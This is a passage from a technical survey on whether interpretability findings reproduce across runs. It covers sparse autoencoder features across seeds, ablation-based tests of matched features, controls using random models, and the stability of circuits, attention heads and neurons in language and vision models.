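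On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction improved at equal sparsity. Dead features fell from about 20% to almost none in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. In a wider SAE on Gemma, decoder agreement between seeds was higher throughout training. Fewer dead features could explain part of that gain. Still, the result shows that agreement can rise without lowering explained variance.

### Optimising the activations for each input

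An ordinary encoder computes all activations in one step, and its mistakes affect how training updates the decoder. The method in *Beyond SAEs*, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each input, it holds the decoder fixed and searches for the non-negative activations that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The penalty makes all activations too small, so ConSDL re-estimates the active ones without the penalty before updating the decoder. Another term pushes apart features that are active on the same input and have similar directions.

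The comparison covered two image models and two language models, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, with three widths and three sparsity levels for each. Seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. In the table, "usable" features are neither dead nor near-duplicates. MP-SAE picks features one at a time, each to explain the part of the input that earlier features left unexplained. iSAE, the method of Nelson and colleagues, includes a penalty on the decoder's geometry.

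| Method | Mean matched cosine | Correlation of activations | Usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

*Beyond SAEs* reports that ConSDL improves decoder agreement by 17.6% over the average of the other six methods, including Matryoshka at 0.53. Its lead over the strongest competitor is only 1.9%. The advantage in activations is larger, at 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best. ConSDL and ReLU also had a small advantage because, among sparsity penalties that gave roughly the right number of active features, the researchers kept the one with the best product of decoder agreement and usable fraction.

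ConSDL explained about as much variance as the other methods, and its main drawback was the extra computation. Training the widest SAEs on Pythia took about ten times as long per token as with TopK. Probing scores hardly changed. Using the five best features on 113 text classification tasks, ConSDL scored 0.78 on Pythia and TopK scored 0.80.

ConSDL increased the number of reproducible features. In one of the widest settings on the image model CLIP, about 9,000 of its 12,288 features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU. A smaller dictionary can't explain this gain. On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including several where the other methods failed. Those data were sparse sums of random directions, as the method assumes, so they favour it more than real activations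 might.

Agreement between runs can be a misleading training target. In an ablation on CLIP, training ConSDL without the term that pushes similar features apart raised the mean matched cosine from 0.78 to 0.85. But about 5,600 of the resulting features were near-duplicates, which can inflate the average because each can match a separate feature in the other run. Removing the duplicates lowered the score to 0.78.

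Optimising for decoder agreement can also lead researchers to reject a useful change. Nelson and colleagues found that their decoder penalty slightly reduced agreement between dictionaries on real activations. But the penalty made feature activations agree substantially better across runs when an idealised encoder computed them. The SAE's own encoder achieved little of this improvement, which fits iSAE's low activation correlation in the table.

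### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combine SAEs from several ordinary training runs instead of changing how each one is trained. They add each feature from several TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 to a pool unless it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature already in it. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the source runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent features and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

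A modest number of source runs supplied enough stable features to make up most of the new SAE, which had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the interpretability score from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores fell slightly on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Pooling therefore gave a more reproducible dictionary of about the same quality, but it required training several SAEs to produce one.

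The brief training also moved some features towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. They note that their result shows only that pooling can avoid a trade-off with explained variance, not that a single training run can.

Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement within such a group comes partly from the loss, so it isn't evidence that the features are real. A fair test would compare SAEs from two groups trained separately. Similarly, a fair test of pooling would be to build two pools from different source runs and match the resulting SAEs.

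Another approach orders the features and requires the first few, and then successively larger sets, to each reconstruct the input. Any gain in the matched fraction must come from this extra requirement on the early features, because matching ignores their order. The evidence for a gain is inconsistent. Matryoshka SAEs, which use a similar scheme, had the lowest decoder agreement in *Beyond SAEs*, while HierarchicalTopK was more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

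### Whether higher agreement means better features

Song and colleagues argue that the field should make consistency a priority because results can't accumulate otherwise. If one team names a feature and traces its effects, another team can build on that work only if it can find the same feature. The synthetic experiments in *Beyond SAEs* give this view some support. Across methods and settings, agreement between decoders correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features.

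The opposing view is that stability is a convenience that researchers can get by restricting what an SAE may learn. The weight penalty removed nine tenths of the features on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. When they changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, instability fell but explained variance got substantially worse. If teams only need to talk about the same features, they can all download the same SAE, but their perfect agreement would not be evidence about the model.

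The argument from cumulative science is therefore strongest for independent rediscovery. Researchers can test whether a training method provides this by checking that the runs start from different weights and that the distance between them falls during training. Archetypal SAEs pass only in part, because they converge from random starts but more slowly than ordinary SAEs.

The ordinary SAE should also get every advantage that the new method has. For archetypal SAEs this meant the same centroids, and for the weight penalty it would mean the same number of live features. ConSDL and pooling use several times as much computation, and longer training alone raises agreement, so they should also be compared with an ordinary SAE trained for correspondingly longer.

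Reporting the number of distinct matched features at equal explained variance would show whether a gain comes from discarding or duplicating features. Finally, the features should do better on a test that doesn't involve a second run and that an SAE with random directions fails. Probing is a weak test of this kind, since the random baselines came within 0.03 of trained SAEs. Recovery of known features is a stronger test, but it is possible only on synthetic data. For real models, steering could serve as the test if the count included the features that nobody could explain.

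## Whether matched features do the same thing

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two features, not what they do. Two features can point the same way and still be active on different inputs. In *Beyond SAEs*, which compares training methods, matched features from one method, MP-SAE, had a mean cosine of 0.82 between runs, but their activations correlated at only 0.49. Researchers who remove or amplify a feature to change a model's behaviour need to know whether its counterpart in another run would have the same effect.

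### Removing a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features do the same thing in vision encoders, which cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. Li used DINOv2 and the image part of SigLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs on the same layer, using an L1 penalty and a different seed for each SAE. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

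Li's "output test" works as follows:

1. Subtract one feature's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction, from every vector at the SAE's layer. Run the remaining layers and record how the encoder's output changes.
2. Go back to the original vectors and do the same with the feature's match in another SAE, using that SAE's own activations. The matches come from the Hungarian algorithm, applied to the decoder directions.
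3. Compare the two changes.

If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. If removing the match changed nothing, the error would be 1. If it caused an equally large but unrelated change, the error would be 2. For a pair to pass, the two changes must have a cosine of at least 0.87.

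Whether a pair passes can depend on which feature is used as the reference. If the other feature has the same effect at half the strength, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes. If the two are swapped, the effect is twice as strong as the reference's, so the error is 1 and the pair fails.

Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with its match in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The table shows the results on 500 images not used for training.

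| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average number of active features per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that passed | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass rate among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |

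In these three settings, every pair with the same effect had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but between 11% and 41% of the pairs that met this threshold had clearly different effects. The settings differ more in how many pairs reach 0.7 than in how many of those have the same effect.

The pass rates hardly changed on another 500 images. They depend somewhat on the bound of 0.25, which Li chose. They ranged from 7.5% to 61% with a stricter bound of 0.1, and from 16% to 75% with a looser bound of 0.5. The order of the settings did not change.

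Most passes came from features that passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. These made up 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 features sampled in each setting, and accounted for 66%, 80% and 82% of the passes. The GPT-2 experiment with 96 seeds showed a similar split, with many features reappearing in nearly every run.

Li designed the test using a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the width to 3,072 raised the pass rate to 70%. But if the samples are representative, the wider SAE still has more features whose match has the same effect, about 2,500 compared with about 2,150. Peng and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had a lower fraction of features with cosine matches but a larger number of them.

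### Could the pairs have passed by chance?

Li checked the test on altered copies of the SAEs. One kind kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder directions among the features, so each feature had a perfect decoder match that was active on different inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting, so two SAEs can have a decoder matched fraction of 100% even if none of their matched features agree in their effects.

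Other controls replaced the second SAE. In one, Li froze the replacement's decoder directions at random values and trained only its other parameters. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting, although these SAEs still explained 81–89% of the variance. This was almost inevitable, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions rarely come close to a trained feature's direction.

In a stricter control, Li trained the second SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, so that its features could concentrate along the same dimensions. Li ran this control in two of the three settings, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed. Concentration along the main directions of variation therefore doesn't explain why the original matches passed in those settings. Finally, Li kept the trained SAEs but swapped the matches among the sampled features. None of the 4,608 swapped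 pairs passed, which rules out the possibility that removing almost any trained feature has the same effect.

The effect of a feature without a good match might be spread over several features of the other SAE. Li tested this by replacing the match with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features. The weighted sum helped only slightly, raising the number of passes on layer 11 of DINOv2 from 1,790 to 1,852. With it, at most 11 of the pairs with a cosine at or below 0.7 passed in any of these three settings.

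This may be compatible with *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, though the two seem to conflict. In that paper, sums of up to 32 features reproduced 57%, by squared size, of a map of influences between layers in Pythia 70M. That corresponds to an error of about 0.43, which would fail Li's bound of 0.25. Several features together may capture much of what a missing feature does without being a good substitute for it.

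### What the thresholds mean for behaviour

In the fourth setting, the chance of passing rises with cosine similarity. The table sorts that setting's 2,560 pairs by the lower of their encoder and decoder cosines.

| Lower of the two cosines | Pairs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 973 | 0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 139 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 147 | 3 (2%) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 156 | 10 (6%) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 243 | 136 (56%) |
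| Above 0.9 | 902 | 889 (99%) |

Pairs between 0.7 and 0.8 count as matches under the usual threshold, but 94% of them failed the output test. The pass rate for all pairs above 0.7 was 80% because most of those pairs were above 0.9. In a study where most matches are just above 0.7, far fewer might have the same effect. A threshold of 0.9 for both cosines would have been much safer here, but it would have missed 149 of the 1,038 pairs that passed.

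Li then searched in steps of 0.01 for the two cut-offs that best reproduced the results of the output test in this setting. The best were a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, which together classified 2,505 of the 2,560 pairs correctly. The same cut-offs misclassified 57, 66 and 86 pairs (2–3%) in the three other settings. Most of these errors were pairs that passed the output test but fell below at least one cut-off. In each setting, at least 98% of the pairs that met both cut-offs passed the test.

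A pair of features that meets these cut-offs will very probably have nearly the same effect on the encoder's output. Bussmann and Leask justified 0.7 with an insertion test of whether a narrower SAE already covers a feature's information. That is a different question, so the two results can both be right.

The encoder cut-off may be lower because two encoder directions can differ along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, so the features respond to the same inputs despite the lower cosine. The exact cut-offs depend on the bound of 0.25 and on the models and SAEs Li used. Researchers working on a language model could run the output test on a sample of pairs and fit their own cut-offs.

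### A cheaper test at the layer itself

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers again for every feature. Li's cheaper alternative compares what the two features add at the SAE's own layer. If the first feature has activation $z_t$ on patch $t$ and decoder direction $d$, it adds $z_t d$ there, and its match adds $z'_t d'$. Because the decoder directions have length one, the error at this layer is

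$$\frac{\sum_t\|z'_t d'-z_t d\|^2}{\sum_t z_t^2}=1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, and $r$ is the norm of the match's list divided by the norm of the first feature's list. Li predicts that a pair will pass the output test if this "layer error" is at most 0.25.

The table works through examples in which the first feature has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four patches.

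| Activations of the match | $c$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row the directions are identical, but each feature is active on two patches and they share only one. Replacing one feature with the other gives an error of 1, the same as removing nothing. In the second row the directions agree less well, but the features are active on the same patches and equally strongly, so the pair passes. In the third row the match is active on the right patches but twice as strongly as it should be.

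The formula also implies that a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the activations have exactly the same pattern. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. A pair with a lower cosine can pass the output test only if the later layers reduce the difference between the two changes.

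The layer error predicted the test results better than the fitted cut-offs did. It made 34, 23 and 34 wrong predictions in the three settings. The output test gave different results on the two halves of the images for 28, 41 and 46 pairs, so there was little room for improvement. On a second sample of features, the layer error mispredicted 33, 32 and 38 pairs, and the cut-offs mispredicted 58, 63 and 63.

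Activations alone predicted a feature's effect about as well as directions did. On new images, a rule that used only $\rho$ was wrong on 41, 57 and 45 pairs, while the rule that used encoder and decoder cosines was wrong on 65, 56 and 81. Papers that report only decoder cosines therefore leave out activation information that is at least as predictive.

On layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.08 seconds for the output test. However, the layer error can miss differences in the output. One pair on layer 11 had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a third set of images, which Li had not used to select the pair. The two changes were similar where Li made them, but the rest of the encoder amplified the difference. The layer error is therefore suited to screening many pairs, but the output test is worth running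 for the edits that matter most.

### How far these results reach

The evidence comes from one author's work on two vision encoders, using SAEs with at most 6,144 features trained on vectors from 4,000 images. The language-model SAEs in most reproducibility studies are wider, and many use TopK. Li's error bars cover the choice of features but not the choice of SAEs, and each setting had only five SAEs.

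Li fixed the output test, its bound and the direction cut-offs before running the three settings, and added the layer error and the control with swapped matches after the main results were known. The advantage of the layer error held on new images and new features, but those features came from the same SAEs.

The results also don't show that matched features have the same meaning. Li planned to use labelled outlines of objects in the images to check whether features that pass keep their names in the other SAE. Over 90% of features did not correspond clearly enough to any labelled object to be named, so Li could not make the comparison.

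*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares decoder directions and also checks activations and causal effects. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous paper under review in 2026, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares several ways of matching features across seeds. It evaluates them by the effects of removing features and by substituting one feature for another.

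### Features from untrained models

Even features that match in direction and effect might reflect the text or the model's architecture rather than anything the model learned. One control is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The random weights included Pythia's own weights before training and random values with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.

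The SAEs on random models often had automatic interpretability scores similar to those on trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest model, but the results overlapped for the largest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and interpretability scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

The difference between the two controls suggests why random models score so well. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for particular tokens. An explanation such as "active on the word 'however'" is easy to write and check. The control with new noise every time lacks this regularity.

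Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In random models, features at every layer tended to activate on only one or a few tokens. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference, because a feature for a single word can be as predictable as a feature for an abstract idea.

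When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds. Agreement between seeds therefore did distinguish this model from a trained one. The SAEs could still get high interpretability scores, so a researcher who looked only at the written explanations could have missed that the model was untrained.

It isn't clear why so few features reappeared. If the features of a random model track single tokens, different runs should at least share features for the most common tokens. The SAEs may instead combine tokens differently in each run, or the random GPT-2 may differ from the random Pythia models in this respect.

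A stricter control would keep the trained token vectors and randomise only the rest of the model, so words with similar meanings would still have similar vectors. Heap and colleagues did this in one of their variants. If many features reappeared across seeds in such a model, their stability would be evidence about the token vectors, not about what the later layers compute.

### SAEs with random parts

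Another control keeps the trained model but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports overall scores for these restricted SAEs that are close to those of fully trained ones, but the scores use the best restricted SAE for each benchmark, and no single one does well on all of them. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing uses the single best feature for each concept.

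| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions stay near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with five restricted versions across two types of SAE and three layers of language models, making 30 comparisons on each benchmark with three seeds each. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on targeted edits. But the differences are often small, so a good score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

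The SAE in the second row is also less constrained than its description suggests. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so up to 36% of their squared length can point elsewhere. Each direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature of the model, so part of this SAE's success may come from real learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves less than 10% free. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for targeted edits only from 0.73 to 0.68.

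A second run with different starting weights would show the weakness of these SAEs much more clearly. Suppose two of them, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, both move as far as they can towards the same feature. Each direction would have a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, but the two would have a cosine of only $0.6^2=0.36$ with each other. Almost none of their features would match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs would do well on the benchmarks.

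### A direction that recurs without a known meaning

Features can also recur without having any known meaning. In the early SAE replication, almost all of the rarely active features had the same encoder direction. The average encoder direction of the rare features in a second SAE, trained with a different seed, had a cosine of 0.96 with that of the first, which is an excellent match by the usual standards.

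The researcher who ran the replication could not work out what the direction meant, even from the texts on which it was strongest. Removing all of the rare features lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. When the researcher trained a new SAE and kept its weights perpendicular to the first direction, another group of rare features sharing a different direction appeared.

One suggested explanation is that these features were useless and dying. The L1 penalty pushes such features to activate less and less often. If the best way to do this depends on the model's activations, the penalty could turn all their encoder directions the same way in every run. The direction would then recur because of how the penalty interacts with the activations, not because the model uses it. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the researcher thought the agreement between seeds might reflect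 a real property of the model.

The decoder directions of the rare features did not agree, so removing one would generally not have the same effect as removing another. Li's output test would therefore probably have rejected most of these matches.

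## Repeating circuit and attention-head findings across samples and retrained models

Like SAE features, findings about attention heads and circuits may depend on a single run. Attention heads are the components of a transformer layer that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Circuits are small sets of a model's components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Most circuit searches don't involve an SAE, so training another SAE can't test their results. Researchers can instead repeat the search with other texts or settings, or retrain the model and see whether it develops the same parts.

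### Circuits found on resampled data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited set of examples. In the Greater-Than task, for instance, a model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version, such as one with the year 1701. For each connection between two components, called an edge, they swap in the value from the corrupted prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average the changes over all examples and keep the edges with the largest averages as the circuit.

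The effect of a single edge varies widely between examples. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly on GPT-2, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. Exact measurement is slow, so researchers commonly estimate the effect from gradients. With one such method, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects the circuits by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and repeating the search on each sample. They also repeated it on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When circuits partly overlap, this index is lower than a matched fraction. For example, two circuits of equal size that share 72% of their edges have a Jaccard index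 of 0.56.

The table gives the average index over all pairs of circuits. In the indirect-object task, the model must identify who received something in a short story, and in the agreement task it must choose the right verb form.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
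| Indirect object | GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Bootstrap samples changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Something besides the resampling probably differed, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is hard to interpret.

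A circuit that disagrees with its model on most inputs explains little, and its instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. But poor circuits don't account for all of the variation. On Greater-Than, the Llama bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only about 21% of inputs, yet their overlaps were still low (0.42 and 0.33).

The search settings can matter even more than the sample. On Greater-Than, two versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. The choice of edges was still far from random. Across 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 with different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits.

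Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. They also want researchers to justify their settings, test others, and show how the circuit changes with the strength of the corruption.

Only one of the eight combinations in the table passes the 0.8 bar on bootstrap samples, and its perfect score looks suspicious because the paper reports no difference between that circuit's output probabilities and the model's, yet an 8% error rate. The bar is also much stricter for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 0.75 and fail, but the same difference between two 25-edge circuits gives an index of 0.92.

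### Whether different circuits do different things

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models and found 75 circuits.

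The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But when Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on tokens from the other bands, edges found for only one band improved performance on the others too. In every model larger than Pythia 70M, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences in edges therefore don't show that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Even repeated searches within one band gave different edges with the same function. Makou and colleagues think this happens because the models have redundant paths, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

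They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate groups of components handled the two rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, rather than only the edges the search selected. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look far more complete than it is.

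A low Jaccard index therefore shows that the circuit diagram is not unique, but it doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms. The two Greater-Than circuits that share three edges might be equivalent in the same way. Their similar error rates don't establish this, because the two circuits could fail on different inputs. The evidence for equivalence comes from simple tasks, mainly copying, and the test could miss accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points.

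Averaging can make a result more stable than the circuit it comes from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers a model by averaging the decoder directions of the SAE features in a circuit. It ran the circuit search on Gemma 2 2B with two samples of examples. For a circuit related to sycophancy, the edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58 between samples, while the resulting steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The vector is reliable enough for steering, but a claim about a particular edge needs better evidence.

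Reproducibility also depends on the level of detail. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits in two protein models with five seeds and kept the components found in at least four. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit met that threshold, but only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons did. Some circuits are stable even at the level of edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0 across three seeds and different subsets of the data for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things.

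Another response to unstable circuits is to discard the unstable parts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of a dataset. By default, they keep only the components that the search selects in more than 95% of runs. On three GPT-2 tasks, this removed 38–75% of the edges without lowering accuracy on prompts like those used in the search. They also prove that the selected components stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. In their standard setting for image models, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example, though larger datasets allow stronger guarantees.

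These circuits can be stable without being faithful to the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits recognised 94% of the images, while the full model recognised 7%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that favoured that class would score well even if it no longer behaved like the model.

### Attention heads in retrained models

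All of these experiments keep the model fixed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead retrained GPT-style language models from different seeds. They used 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each of the two 12-layer configurations.

They compare heads by their attention matrices, which list how much each token attends to each earlier token and to itself. The matrices refer to the same tokens in every model, so they can be compared directly. The method has four steps:

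1. Run 100 prompts through two models and record every head's attention matrices.
2. Take one head from the first model and compute its average cosine similarity, over all prompts, with each head in the same layer of the second model.
3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat this for all the other models, and average the results to get the head's stability.

This is nearest-neighbour matching without a threshold, much like MMCS for SAE features. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability fell further in the middle layers of deeper models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly and left the pattern unchanged.

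A cosine of 0.70 means something different here than it does for SAE directions, because unrelated attention matrices already have a lot in common. Attention weights are never negative, and in every head the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, while another attends only to the previous token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine between their matrices is

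$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall could simply reflect the lower similarity between unrelated heads.

The dip in the middle layers could be partly an artefact too. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the first and last layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are the most distinct. A head with many similar neighbours has more chances of a close match, as in the crowded pair of SAEs. Subtracting each head's average similarity to the others in its layer would show roughly how much of the dip remains.

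Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made heads more stable in the eight- and 12-layer models and in all attention-only models. It barely changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues therefore suspect that growing weights cause some of the instability.

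Unstable heads can still matter for prediction. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. Unstable SAE features in GPT-2, by contrast, contributed little to prediction.

The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. Rotating the activation space doesn't change CKA, so it is a looser test than matching individual heads. The size of the gap between the two results therefore has no clear meaning, but the residual stream's stability still helps explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions.

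*Logic Before Language* (2026) also found that the pattern of similarity between layers was nearly the same across three seeds. But the models' transformer blocks came from an earlier stage of training. If all three runs began with the same blocks, they shared most of their starting weights, which would make agreement more likely.

### Neurons, rotations and timing

In earlier work on language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur after retraining. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, at two sizes. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models, using activations on 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons. The rotated version serves as a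 null baseline because rotation keeps a layer's information but destroys its individual neurons.

They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up, keeps the 0.5 threshold but applies it to each of the other models separately, so its counts would not be directly comparable.

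The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. They were active less often than other neurons, whereas SAE features that are active frequently tend to be more reproducible. The overall arrangement of neurons often recurred even where single neurons didn't. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote particular next tokens became more common after the middle layers, but neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them in the final layers.

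Despite the low share of universal neurons, the models may have learned the same features. They could represent those features along different directions, so that no single neuron matches. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for this view, based on small transformers and Pythia 70M, and reports that features of retrained models match once a rotation has aligned the two activation spaces. However, in a space of $d$ dimensions, some rotation will perfectly align any set of $d$ perpendicular directions with any other such set, so a convincing test has to fit the rotation on some features and check the match on others.

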